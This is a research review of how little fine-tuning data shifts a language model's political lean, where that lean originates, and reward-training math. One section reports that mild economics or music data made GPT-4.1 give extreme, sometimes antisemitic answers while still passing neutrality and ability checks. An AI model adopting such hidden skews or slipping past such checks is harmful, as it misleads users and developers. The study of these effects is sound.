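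GPT-4 had both written the training answers and graded the results, so the copies might have scored well just by imitating its partisan phrases. To check, Chen and colleagues gave the copies the Political Compass Test and had another model, Claude 3 Sonnet, grade the answers. Across the six training topics, Llama-2-7B moved an average of 0.64 to the left after left-leaning training and 0.15 to the right after right-leaning training. GPT-3.5 moved an average of 0.56 to the left and 0.81 to the right. The shift therefore went beyond imitation of GPT-4's phrasing, but the easier direction depended on the model.

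The size of these shifts is also hard to take at face value because Chen and colleagues collected answers with a template that asks for a response reflecting "a distinct political ideology". Ordinary users don't ask for that, and the request probably pushed the scores towards the extremes.

### How small the dose can be

The claim that a hundred examples are enough comes from another experiment by Chen and colleagues. They trained Llama-2-7B on 100, 500 or about 1,000 pairs about gender and sexuality and tested it on the economy, race and immigration. This is one of the few studies that varied the number of training examples in both political directions.

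On the economy and race, where the model started well to the left, 100 left-leaning pairs moved the score close to −1, and 500 added little. A hundred right-leaning pairs moved it considerably to the right, and more pairs moved it further, though each increase had less effect. On immigration, where the model started nearly neutral, 100 left-leaning pairs moved the score to about −0.7, while 100 right-leaning pairs made almost no difference. Adding more right-leaning pairs moved the score slowly to the right.

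The right-leaning answers about gender were unusually weak, which makes the immigration result less convincing as evidence that steering to the right takes more examples. GPT-4 labelled only 43% of the right-leaning answers right-leaning, 49% neutral and 8% left-leaning, while it labelled 98% of their left-leaning counterparts left-leaning. A hundred left-leaning pairs therefore contained more than twice as many answers with the intended lean as a hundred right-leaning pairs. Weak answers may be only part of the explanation, because the same asymmetry appeared on immigration at the full dose with answers about guns, for which the labels were nearly equal on the two sides.

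Chen and colleagues also diluted the political data by mixing 1,000 pairs about gender with 52,000 general instructions from Alpaca, so that only about 2% of the training data was political. The mixture still shifted the model substantially, in a pattern similar to that of the undiluted data. Training on Alpaca alone moved Llama-2-7B to the left, so a developer who mixes such data with a rightward correction could unknowingly work against it.

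Larger models were easier to steer. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-2-XL (1.6 billion parameters), Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5, which they assumed had more than 13 billion parameters. After training, GPT-3.5 generally scored furthest in the intended direction, left or right, and GPT-2-XL scored the least far. Ji and colleagues likewise found that larger models respond more strongly to new data of either kind. But Chen and colleagues' four models also differ in age and training data, so size may not be the only cause.

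### Two hundred answers about economics

The most thorough recent experiment used much less data. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on answers to 200 questions about economics. One set of answers leaned right, another leaned left and a third was balanced. All three sets were written in dry academic prose, without slurs or conspiracy theories.

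One question was what determines the best tax base. The right-leaning answer was that taxes on capital and profits discourage investment, and that taxing consumption is better. The left-leaning answer was that capital income goes mostly to the rich and should be taxed fully. An economist could defend either. Each copy was trained on its 200 answers four times, or about 180,000 tokens in total. RightWingGPT was trained on over 13 million.

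Graham and colleagues then asked the copies about ten subjects outside economics, such as criminal justice, medicine, education and cultural taste. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the shift is the difference from the original model's grade. They repeated the experiment with three other datasets: the economics answers rewritten in a chatbot's style, 62 practical questions about business and finance, and 100 questions about music. In the music data, the right-leaning answers expressed a preference for country music and the left-leaning ones for hip-hop, pop and indie. Averaging the published results over the ten subjects gives these shifts.

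| Training data | Questions | Shift right after right-leaning answers | Shift left after left-leaning answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, academic prose | 200 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Economics, chatbot style | 200 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Practical finance | 62 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Musical taste | 100 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

Neither direction has a consistent advantage. In the academic version, the average shifts in the two directions are nearly identical, but individual subjects differ. Answers on criminal justice moved 0.32 to the right and 0.20 to the left, while those on health and medicine moved 0.17 to the right and 0.23 to the left. On new questions about economics, GPT-4.1 started at 0.54, with almost equal room to move either way, and moved 0.23 to the right or 0.26 to the left.

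A developer can also cause such a shift unintentionally. Graham and colleagues trained one copy on 50 answers written in the style of a human-resources consultant, on topics such as office attendance and pronouns. Its answers on unrelated subjects moved left about 90% as far as those of the copy trained on the left-leaning economics answers.

Because a model graded these answers, Graham and colleagues also ran two tests that didn't need a grader. In the first, the copies chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option on 159 questions. The copy trained on right-leaning economics chose the left-leaning option 23% of the time, and the copy trained on left-leaning economics chose it 84% of the time. In the second, the copies answered 1,506 survey questions from the Pew Research Center, and the researchers measured how much closer the answers were to Democrats' than to Republicans'. The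 gap was 0.047 for the original GPT-4.1. Training on left-leaning economics widened it to 0.072, and training on right-leaning economics reduced it to 0.008.

The last figure matters because being equally distant from both parties is one plausible meaning of neutrality. By that measure, 200 answers about economics removed most of GPT-4.1's lean.

Training on the academic version of the balanced answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right on all ten subjects, by 0.05 on average. Graham and colleagues conclude that balanced economics has right-leaning implications relative to the original model. The original model may instead have leaned left, so that any training towards even-handed answers counted as a move to the right. Style also mattered, because the effect nearly disappeared when the same content was written in the style of a chatbot. In any case, a model can move against its lean without being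 trained on partisan examples.

### Where the two directions came apart

Graham and colleagues also report much less symmetric results. They gave the original GPT-4.1, without fine-tuning it, a system prompt containing five of the training answers and an instruction to continue in the same style, perspective and values on every topic. On new economics questions, the prompt produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did: 0.21 out of 0.26 to the right, and 0.17 out of 0.24 to the left.

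On the other ten subjects, five left-leaning answers still moved the model 0.15 to the left on average, but five right-leaning answers moved it only 0.01 to the right. On criminal justice, the right-leaning answers even moved it slightly to the left. GPT-4.1 extended a progressive view of taxes to medicine and policing but hardly extended a conservative one, although the prompt told it to. This is the clearest sign in the study of a pull to the left, but fine-tuning on 200 answers was enough to overcome it.

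Diluting the training data produced a second asymmetry between the leftward and rightward shifts. In a pilot with one model for each direction, Graham and colleagues mixed the 200 economics answers with 200 answers about programming, productivity and everyday tasks. The leftward shift fell to 0.10, about half its former size, but remained significant on all ten subjects. The rightward shift fell to 0.02 and remained significant only on the environment and on science and technology. They attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's leftward prior, since dilution weakens training against the prior more than training along it.

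That reading supports the first claim in the argument about lean, that steering a model against its lean takes more optimization pressure. But style may account for some of the difference. Just rewriting the economics answers in a chatbot's style cut the rightward shift from 0.20 to 0.13 and the leftward shift from 0.19 to 0.16. If the generic answers pulled the model back towards its usual style, that would be another reason for the rightward shift to weaken more. The pilot also had only one run on each side, which is little evidence for a general rule, and the diluted data in Chen and colleagues' experiment still moved Llama-2-7B.

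The generic answers were part of the same training run, so the pilot doesn't show whether a correction would survive later training. The other experiments in this line tested their copies without any further training, so they don't show this either.

The results for a second model are harder to interpret, because the direction in which it moved further depends on the test. Graham and colleagues trained Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google, on the same economics answers. According to the judge, it moved 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. In the forced choice between two options, it moved 0.18 to the right and 0.07 to the left.

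Even Gemma's starting position depended on the test. The judge placed its answers at 0.58, slightly left of the midpoint, but in the forced choice it picked the left-leaning option only 39% of the time. So on each test, the economics data moved Gemma further in the direction it already leaned. This is the pattern we would expect if steering along the lean is easier. If the results depended instead on how much room Gemma had to move in each direction, we would expect the opposite.

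The pattern is suggestive, but the midpoint of each scale depends on which questions and options the researchers chose. The music data also don't fit the pattern, because they moved Gemma further right than left on both tests (0.04 against 0.02 with the judge, and 0.26 against 0.15 in the forced choice). Graham and colleagues tried three combinations of training length and number of added parameters with the economics data. The size of the shifts varied, but the larger shift was still leftward with the judge and rightward in the forced choice.

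### Extreme answers from mild data

A political shift that is easy to train may also spread beyond its intended target. Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts about hard-right views, such as race science and antisemitism, and 85 about hard-left views, such as denial of communist atrocities and support for revolutionary violence. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme).

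| Training data | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Right-leaning musical taste | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Left-leaning musical taste | 0.28 | 0.40 |

When asked for the best case for violent revolution, the copy trained on left-leaning economics produced an argument that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. When asked what it thought about Black people, the copy trained on right-leaning economics produced an answer that attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences rather than discrimination. Neither training set had answers about revolution or race.

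Fine-tuning on a narrow set of academic answers seems to have raised these scores by weakening GPT-4.1's general restraint, with the answers' political slant as an additional influence. Training on balanced economics answers raised the score on the hard-right prompts as much as training on right-leaning ones did, and the right-leaning answers also raised the score on the hard-left prompts by 0.20. Bach and colleagues similarly found that even harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

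Many of the 170 prompts push for an extreme answer, so Graham and colleagues chose eight that only ask for an opinion on topics such as immigrants, white people or gay marriage, and collected 20 answers to each. The original model and the copy trained on balanced economics gave no extreme answers. The copy trained on left-leaning economics gave extreme answers 1% of the time, and the copy trained on right-leaning economics did so 28% of the time. For the question about Jewish people, the right-leaning copy's rate was 70%. When the training data was about musical taste instead of economics, the rates were 6% for the left-leaning copy and 51% for the right-leaning one.

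Nearly all the questions concern ethnic groups, sexuality or women, where an extreme answer is most likely to be a right-wing one, so this doesn't show that rightward steering is so much more dangerous. Questions about landlords, billionaires or the police might have produced a different ratio. Style also mattered, since right-leaning economics in the style of a chatbot produced extreme answers only 2% of the time.

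The copy that gave extreme answers 28% of the time was also almost equally close to Democrats and Republicans on the Pew questions. A developer who checked for neutrality with that survey alone would have approved it. Ordinary tests of ability would not have revealed the problem either, because the copy solved 94.1% of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 94.6% for the original model.

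### Why so little data is enough

Part of the explanation is that the original model could already write from either side, so fine-tuning only had to make one side the default. RightWingGPT learned partly from conservative answers that GPT-3.5 had written, and five examples in a prompt were enough to make GPT-4.1 answer economics questions from the right or the left.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) investigated why training a model on answers about taxes also changes its answers about policing. They studied four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and examined their neurons, which are small units in a model's layers. For each token, a neuron produces a number called its activation, which later parts of the model use to compute the next word.

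Zhang and colleagues used Chen and colleagues' data to train a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of a model on each of the six topics. They ran both copies over the same text and compared the activations, giving each neuron the score

*S* = √( Σ(*a*_right − *a*_left)² / *T* ),

where *a*_right and *a*_left are the neuron's activations in the two copies at a given token, and *T* is the number of tokens in the answers. A neuron with a high score behaves very differently in the two copies. Zhang and colleagues called a neuron "general" if its score passed a threshold on all six topics, and "topic-specific" if it passed on some topic but not on all. General neurons made up about 4.35% of the total and topic-specific ones about 0.65%. Most of them lay in the top layers, close to the output.

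A high score shows only that a neuron changed along with the politics of the answers. To test whether the neurons influence those answers, Zhang and colleagues used activation patching. They recorded the activations of the general neurons in a right-leaning copy and inserted them into the original model while it was writing, leaving everything else alone. The original models mostly leaned left, and the inserted activations moved their answers to the right across topics. Patching the neurons for one topic moved the answers on that topic a good deal and the others only a little.

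If political direction is largely a shared setting of this kind, not stored separately for every subject, that would help explain why fine-tuning shifts it so quickly. Two hundred answers about economics would all push the same neurons the same way, and those neurons would then affect answers on crime and medicine too.

This would help steering left as much as steering right, but the patching tests that Zhang and colleagues describe only move models to the right. The score can't reveal a difference between the directions either. It squares the difference between the two copies' activations, so the result is the same whichever is higher, and the formula leaves out the original model. The score would therefore not show if a neuron needed a large change to move answers right but only a small one to move them left.

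The general neurons are also only part of the mechanism. When Zhang and colleagues kept them fixed during fine-tuning, the spread to other topics fell by only 20% on average. Other neurons may have compensated, or the threshold may have missed some that matter. The distinction between general and topic-specific neurons is also rough, because a neuron that passes the threshold on five of the six topics still counts as topic-specific.

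Graham and colleagues found a sign of shared encoding when they asked their copies 160 questions about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. The original GPT-4.1 chose right over left 44.5% of the time. After academic economics training, the right-leaning copy chose right 49.0% of the time and the left-leaning copy 36.1%. Choices between east and west did not change, so the effect probably comes from the political meanings of the words "left" and "right".

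The same training can also move a model's answers right on some topics and left on others. Graham and colleagues trained another copy on answers by an imaginary music professor with a snobbish love of the classics. Its answers moved 0.19 to the right on personal relationships, but 0.08 to the left on the environment and 0.10 to the left on politics outside the West. Graham and colleagues suggest that a model infers what sort of person would give the training answers and answers other questions as that person would. Such a professor could easily be conservative about manners and progressive about the climate. On this account, the few examples shift the model's answers because they identify a familiar character, and the political shift depends on which character the model infers.

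## Whether the lean comes from pretraining text or from later training

Elasticity pulls a chatbot back towards its base model, so its effect on political training depends on the base model's lean. It would make a left lean harder to correct if the lean came from pretraining text, but easier if it came from harmlessness training. The argument that a left lean resists correction counts both sources as obstacles, which is inconsistent with elasticity.

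| Where the lean came from | Where the base model stands | What a correction to the centre does | What elasticity predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | At least as far left as the chatbot | Moves the chatbot away from its base model | The correction is hard to make and wears off |
| Harmlessness or preference training | Near the centre | Moves the chatbot back to its base model | The correction is easy and lasts, and the lean itself is fragile |
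| Both | Between the centre and the chatbot | Moves the chatbot back to its base model, then past it | The correction is easy as far as the base model's position and hard beyond it |

The lean may come from both pretraining and later training. Suppose a base model favours abolishing the death penalty in 60 answers out of 100, the finished chatbot does so in 75, and the developer wants 50. The first 15 points of the reduction return the chatbot to the base model's rate, and the last 10 take it below that rate.

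### The politics of the training data

Ceron and colleagues measured the political content of the training data of three open model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which they chose because their training corpora don't overlap. They randomly sampled 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's main pretraining corpus and 200,000 from most of the other datasets, and used all of OLMo 3's preference data. They excluded code, mathematics and non-English text.

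Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, labelled each document left, neutral or right. A document counted as leaning if either model labelled it left or right. If they disagreed about the side, Gemma's label decided.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, second round of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
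| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Every dataset leans left, and the post-training data lean furthest. About 2.5% of post-training documents lean left or right, compared with 5.4% in the pretraining corpora. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents rises because the right-leaning share falls by more than four-fifths between Dolma 3 and the fine-tuning data, while the left-leaning share falls by two-fifths. The ratio also rises in the data for OLMo 2, the previous generation, from 2.75 in the main corpus to nearly 12 in the fine-tuning data.

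The classifier makes many mistakes, and most of the known ones are failures to identify left-leaning text. On 2,923 news articles with human labels, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. There were 1.83 left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one, but the published error rates imply the classifier would have reported about 1.39. It did better on 145 political documents from OLMo's pretraining data, finding 89% of the right-leaning ones and 81% of the left-leaning ones. The true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning text are therefore probably higher than the published ones.

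Other errors could have the opposite effect. The classifier gave a political label to 14% of the neutral news articles. It must mislabel neutral web pages far less often, since it found a lean in only about 6% of Dolma 3. But neutral documents are so common that even rare mislabeling could account for a good part of that 6%.

The classifier's instructions also listed support for social justice as a sign of the left. In the fine-tuning data, several of the most common topics among political documents have keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respectful". The classifier could easily label a polite refusal to joke about an ethnic group as left-leaning. Whether that label is an error or a correct reading of what harmlessness training teaches depends on whether one considers such a refusal political.

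As a check that relies less on a classifier, Ceron and colleagues looked up documents from 94 news sites whose lean they knew. Left-leaning sites supplied between 80% and 86% of the matched documents in the three corpora that record web addresses. But 74 of the 94 sites (79%) were left-leaning, so a crawl that drew equally on every site would have given nearly the same result.

### What a correlation over eight issues can show

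A left-leaning corpus need not produce a left-leaning model, so Ceron and colleagues also compared the stances in the data with those in the models' answers. The 239 statements that they put to the models came from voting advice websites in seven European countries and covered eight issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. A model's stance on each issue runs from −1 (always against) to +1 (always in favour). For a dataset, the stance is

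(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*),

where *S* and *O* are the numbers of documents that support and oppose the policy. GPT-5.4-mini labelled those documents. On 200 hand-labelled ones, an average of 78% of its labels for an issue were right, and it found 84% of what it should have.

Across seven pairs of model and dataset, the average correlation was 0.88. OLMo 3's base model had a correlation of 0.92 with its main corpus, and the fine-tuned version had a correlation of 0.96 with the fine-tuning data. Falcon 2's correlation with RefinedWeb was 0.88. Pythia's correlation with the Pile was 0.66, which was not statistically significant, and many of Pythia's answers were unusable.

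The correlation is informative. On law and order, for instance, most of the datasets and most of the models have a weak stance. But the estimates are imprecise because they are based on only eight issues, and the 95% interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98.

A correlation also ignores the strength of the lean. A model whose stance on every issue was exactly half as strong as its corpus's would have a correlation of 1 with that corpus, so the correlation doesn't show whether training strengthened or weakened the lean. It also doesn't show that the corpus caused the lean. Being on the left means supporting the policy on four of the eight issues and opposing it on the other four, so any two left-leaning sets of opinions will tend to correlate. For example, a moderate left-wing party's manifesto would probably correlate well with Dolma 3, even though it wasn't produced by training on that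 corpus.

The correlation also cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training, because the pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average and the post-training data lean the same way on every issue. Ceron and colleagues describe their correlations as associative, not causal, but still infer that pretraining had already established the match, because the correlation rose only from 0.91 with OLMo 3's second pretraining dataset to 0.96 after fine-tuning. The intervals around those two figures, 0.59–0.98 and 0.80–0.99, overlap too much for the small rise to mean anything.

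The base model's answers are better evidence. OLMo 3's base model took the same side as the later versions on all eight issues, though more weakly, and its stance was statistically significant on six. So at least one model leaned left before post-training, which then strengthened the lean. Pythia is a partial exception, because it slightly favoured restricting migration although its corpus was slightly against it.

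Even this comparison depends on pretraining and later training being clearly separate, and developers mix the two. Ceron and colleagues list FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers, among the pretraining sources for OLMo 2. A base model may therefore learn some chatbot behavior during pretraining.

### Base models that barely answer

Most other measurements of base models are weakened because the models often don't answer the question. In Rozado's 2024 tests, the base models' scores were mostly indistinguishable from scores produced by picking answers at random. They also varied more between repetitions, with a median variation of 18% of the average score, compared with 7% for chatbots.

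In 2025, Rozado tested base models by having them write text as well as answer questionnaires. In their writing, the models used phrases typical of Democrats in Congress slightly more than phrases typical of Republicans, produced mostly left-leaning policy recommendations and described left-of-centre public figures a little more warmly. They scored near the centre only on the questionnaires. On an index combining these measures, every base model was less biased than the least biased chatbot.

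This looks like the mixed case, in which pretraining produces a small lean and post-training enlarges it. But Rozado warns that incoherent text may make a base model's lean look milder than it is. If half of a base model's answers were noise, its score would be about half its true lean. A base model that leaned as far left as the chatbot would then appear to lean mildly, and correcting it would be as hard as the resistance argument claims.

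*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) shows that a base model's answers to a questionnaire can be uninformative. OLMo's base model answered "no" to all 1,222 questions, and instruction tuning changed only 66 answers to "yes". A 70-billion-parameter Llama base model gave "yes" an average probability of 55%, with a spread of 9 points. Its instruction-tuned version averaged 50%, with a spread of 41 points. Post-training hardly changed Llama's average but made its answers much firmer, which could make an existing lean visible without creating it.

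Rozado similarly suggested in 2024 that pretraining may leave a lean that emerges only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning data are politically neutral. He also suggested that ChatGPT's lean may have spread to other chatbots during post-training, because developers have trained some of them on its text, though he doubted that this could explain every model he tested.

Older work mostly found that a model's political lean differs between pretraining and later training. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes several studies, including one from 2023 by Santurkar and colleagues, as showing that instruction-tuned models lean further left than their base models. But according to *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that political biases in pretraining corpora carry over into a model's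 later predictions. These findings are compatible if pretraining and later training both contribute to the lean.

*Digital Pantheon* (2026), which describes models trained to speak for political parties, states that a model given only supervised fine-tuning returns to a prior of "encyclopedic neutrality" under hostile prompting. If this is right, progressive and conservative models would both fall back towards the middle. The paper gives this claim as a reason for adding preference training, not as a measured result, and the neutrality could itself come from post-training.

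### Following stances through post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) post-trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and saved copies throughout, so they could compare more than the first and last versions. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

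Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly, and how they changed depended on the dataset. When Bhatia and colleagues trained the smallest Llama on WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and GPT-3.5, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. When they used Alpaca, the neutral share hardly moved and the supportive share rose by 0.15. Each shift was toward the most common stance in the dataset. Of the documents sampled on the 11 topics, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

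Neither Alpaca nor WildChat was built to teach politics. The Alpaca result agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that training on Alpaca alone moved Llama-2-7B to the left, though a model that had learned to agree with whatever it is asked about would also seem to support immigration. The WildChat result shows that models can pick up another chatbot's manner from its text, as Rozado suggested, but here they picked up neutrality.

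Preference training changed the answers less. Bhatia and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, with three algorithms: PPO, which uses a reward model; direct preference optimization (DPO); and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting point. They call the changes minimal, which understates some of them. On climate change, the supportive share rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO.

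The net movement is the change in support minus the change in opposition. A positive figure is a move to the left on these topics.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | −0.08 | +0.19 |
| Climate change | +0.21 | −0.09 | +0.30 |

The same preference data moved the model left under two algorithms and, on two of the topics, slightly right under the third. Finding the source of a lean therefore requires examining the training algorithm as well as the data.

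Bhatia and colleagues also made pairs of opposing answers to 9,453 prompts for preference training. On immigration, the smallest Llama model already leaned toward support after fine-tuning, and using DPO to favor supportive answers strengthened that lean. Using DPO to favor opposing answers shifted it partway toward opposition, but opposition never became its main stance. PPO hardly moved the model in either direction because the KL penalty kept it close to the fine-tuned version.

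This supports the claim that training against a lean takes more pressure, but the obstacle is, unexpectedly, the model's earlier fine-tuning. DPO and PPO both measure change from the fine-tuned model, so the difficulty was in moving the model away from its fine-tuning, whatever its pretraining corpus contained. A developer could remove that obstacle by replacing the fine-tuning data, without changing the corpus. Bhatia and colleagues also mention a 2026 post by Josh Engels and others, which traces the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini to supervised fine-tuning.

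### When the fine-tuning data are balanced

If pretraining leaves a hidden left lean that any fine-tuning brings out, fine-tuning on politically balanced data should still produce a left-leaning model. Liu, Xu and colleagues come close to testing this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026). They selected 200 survey questions that most Democrats answer one way and most Republicans another, and rewrote some of them in 25 versions each. They then fine-tuned base models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families on mixtures that ranged from all Republican to all Democratic answers, in steps of 10 percentage points.

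The score is the share of Democratic answers among those that match either party's majority. The researchers also tested pairs of groups defined by education and religion. Across all the pairs, models trained on balanced data usually scored close to 0.5. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.00 after fine-tuning on only Republican answers and 0.99 after fine-tuning on only Democratic ones. Any lean from pretraining had almost no effect on the model's answers to the questions that the fine-tuning covered.

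The test is imperfect because ordinary fine-tuning data don't contain Republican answers to half the questions. They don't cover most political subjects, so a lean from pretraining may remain on those subjects. On questions outside the training set, the mixture still shifted the answers, but less, and raising one side's share of the examples above about 70% made little further difference.

Liu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning exaggerates an imbalance in its data. On the questions covered in training, all the models were more one-sided than the data when they answered directly. When they were asked to reason first, their answers came close to the proportions in the data. This exaggeration would let a modest surplus of left-leaning answers in a fine-tuning set produce a much stronger lean in the chatbot, and the same would be true of a surplus of conservative answers.

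### Harmlessness and honesty as causes

Some accounts name one source of the lean without testing it. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) attributes the lean to web text, particularly from Western societies, on the grounds that models with different designs and training methods have such similar leans. Similar post-training data would explain the resemblance equally well, as it would for Grok and ChatGPT.

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, attributes the lean to post-training and argues that it is unavoidable. Developers train chatbots to be harmless, which in practice means avoiding hate speech, harassment and exclusion. He argues that these aims rest on harm and fairness, the moral concerns that matter most to progressives. Conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, but no major developer instructs its chatbot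 to honour authority or tradition. Training for honesty adds to the lean, because a truthful chatbot will contradict people who deny climate change or vaccine efficacy, and such people are more common on the far right.

Hagendorff cites Rozado's 2024 paper for the claim that the lean comes from post-training, but Rozado wrote that his results could not settle the question. The argument also applies to only some political questions. A chatbot can avoid slurs without favoring a higher tax on capital, and a concern for preventing harm can support either side on the death penalty, depending on how much weight one gives deterrence and wrongful convictions.

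Bhatia and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on harmlessness. They also trained on HH-RLHF, a public set of human judgments about helpful and harmless answers. With all three algorithms, the model's stances on abortion stayed about where fine-tuning had left them. In this dataset, as in UltraFeedback, the preferred and rejected answers usually differed in tone, length or style and seldom in political stance. These findings count against the idea that raters' preferences for harmless answers push a model to the left, although a company's private data may be different. If harmlessness training does contribute, it is more likely to do so through the example answers used in fine-tuning, because refusals and remarks about stereotypes seem to be common there.

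There is some evidence that training models to be truthful contributes to the lean. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* reports a 2024 finding by Fulay and colleagues that optimizing for truthfulness strengthened a left lean in larger models. The word "strengthened" implies that the lean was already there.

If Hagendorff is right, correcting the lean should be easy and the correction should last, but it would make the model less harmless and less accurate, because the developer would be undoing the training that produced those qualities.

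### Different sources for different issues

The source of the lean may differ by issue, because fine-tuning data are much more one-sided than web text on some issues and about as one-sided on others. The stances below come from Ceron and colleagues' published counts of supporting and opposing documents in OLMo 2's data.

| Issue | Main pretraining corpus | Fine-tuning data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
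| Liberal society (minority rights, gender equality) | +0.58 | +0.94 | +0.85 |
| Environmental protection | +0.60 | +0.94 | +0.89 |
| Welfare state | +0.53 | +0.85 | +0.78 |
| Open foreign policy | +0.23 | +0.71 | +0.59 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.17 | −0.67 | −0.36 |
| Law and order | −0.15 | −0.39 | −0.22 |
| Free-market economic policy | −0.52 | −0.42 | −0.55 |
| Budget restraint | −0.56 | −0.53 | −0.78 |

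The fine-tuning data are far more one-sided than the pretraining corpus on minority rights and migration, but the corpus is already as far left as the fine-tuning data on free markets and budgets. Some of the fine-tuning counts are small, with only 73 documents on budgets, but OLMo 3 shows the same division. Its fine-tuning data have a significantly stronger stance than its pretraining corpora on the first five issues in the table and on none of the last three.

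If models follow their data, elasticity implies that moving a chatbot to the centre should be easy on migration and hard on taxes and markets. The change on migration would mostly undo post-training, while the change on taxes and markets would work against the pretraining prior.

The evidence from economic questions does not support that prediction. Training GPT-3.5 on Chen and colleagues' right-leaning pairs moved its answers about the economy most of the way from one end of the scale to the other. However, OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's pretraining text, so the model's economic lean may have come from something else.

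## What must be held equal when two directions are compared

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5's answers on the economy moved much further right than left. This doesn't show that steering right was easier, because the answers started close to the left end of the scale and had less room to move left. The same caution applies to results that point the other way. Judging whether one direction is harder requires a rule for which two changes count as equal, and different rules can give opposite answers.

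Reward training with a KL penalty is a good place to start, because a formula gives the price of every change.

### What a reward does to a probability

Let π₀(*x*) be the probability of answer *x* before training, π(*x*) its probability afterwards and *r*(*x*) its reward. The developer looks for the model that maximizes

E[*r*(*x*)] − β · KL(π, π₀),

which is the average reward of the model's own answers minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why developers need the penalty. Without it, the ideal model would give only the answer with the highest reward, every time, and would lose the variety of normal text.

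KL(π, π₀) is the average of ln(π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)) over the new model's answers. Substituting this and collecting the terms turns the objective into

β ln *Z* − β · KL(π, π\*), with π\*(*x*) = π₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The term β ln *Z* is the same for every model. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is π\*. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(*r*/β).

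Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference. The starting model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. Evidence of a given strength shifts an evenly split prior much more than a lopsided one, so a reward of a given size changes a model's answers much more when the model starts out evenly split between them.

For a political example, suppose that every answer leans either left or right, that all left-leaning answers earn one reward and that all right-leaning answers earn another. Dividing the formula for one kind by the formula for the other gives

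new odds = old odds × exp(margin/β),

where the odds are the ratio of one kind of answer to the other and the margin is the difference between their rewards. The margin that a developer needs is therefore β times the change in the logarithm of the odds.

### Four changes to one chatbot

Suppose a chatbot answers left 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. Reducing that to 20% makes the odds 1 to 4, a sixteenfold change that requires a margin of β ln 16, or 2.77β. The KL divergence is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.2), or 0.832 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The margin and KL divergence for smaller changes can be calculated the same way.

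| Left-leaning answers after training | Change from 80% | Reward margin | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 points along the lean | 1.56β | 0.094 |
| 65% | 15 points against the lean | 0.77β | 0.061 |
| 50% | 30 points against the lean | 1.39β | 0.223 |
| 20% | 60 points against the lean | 2.77β | 0.832 |

Fully reversing a model's lean takes a large change, but moving it 15 points against the lean takes a smaller change than moving it 15 points along it. For a model that starts with 80% left-leaning answers, the step against the lean needs half the reward margin and two-thirds of the KL divergence. Reaching 95% means removing three-quarters of the right-leaning answers, while dropping to 65% means raising their share from 20% to 35%, which is less than double.

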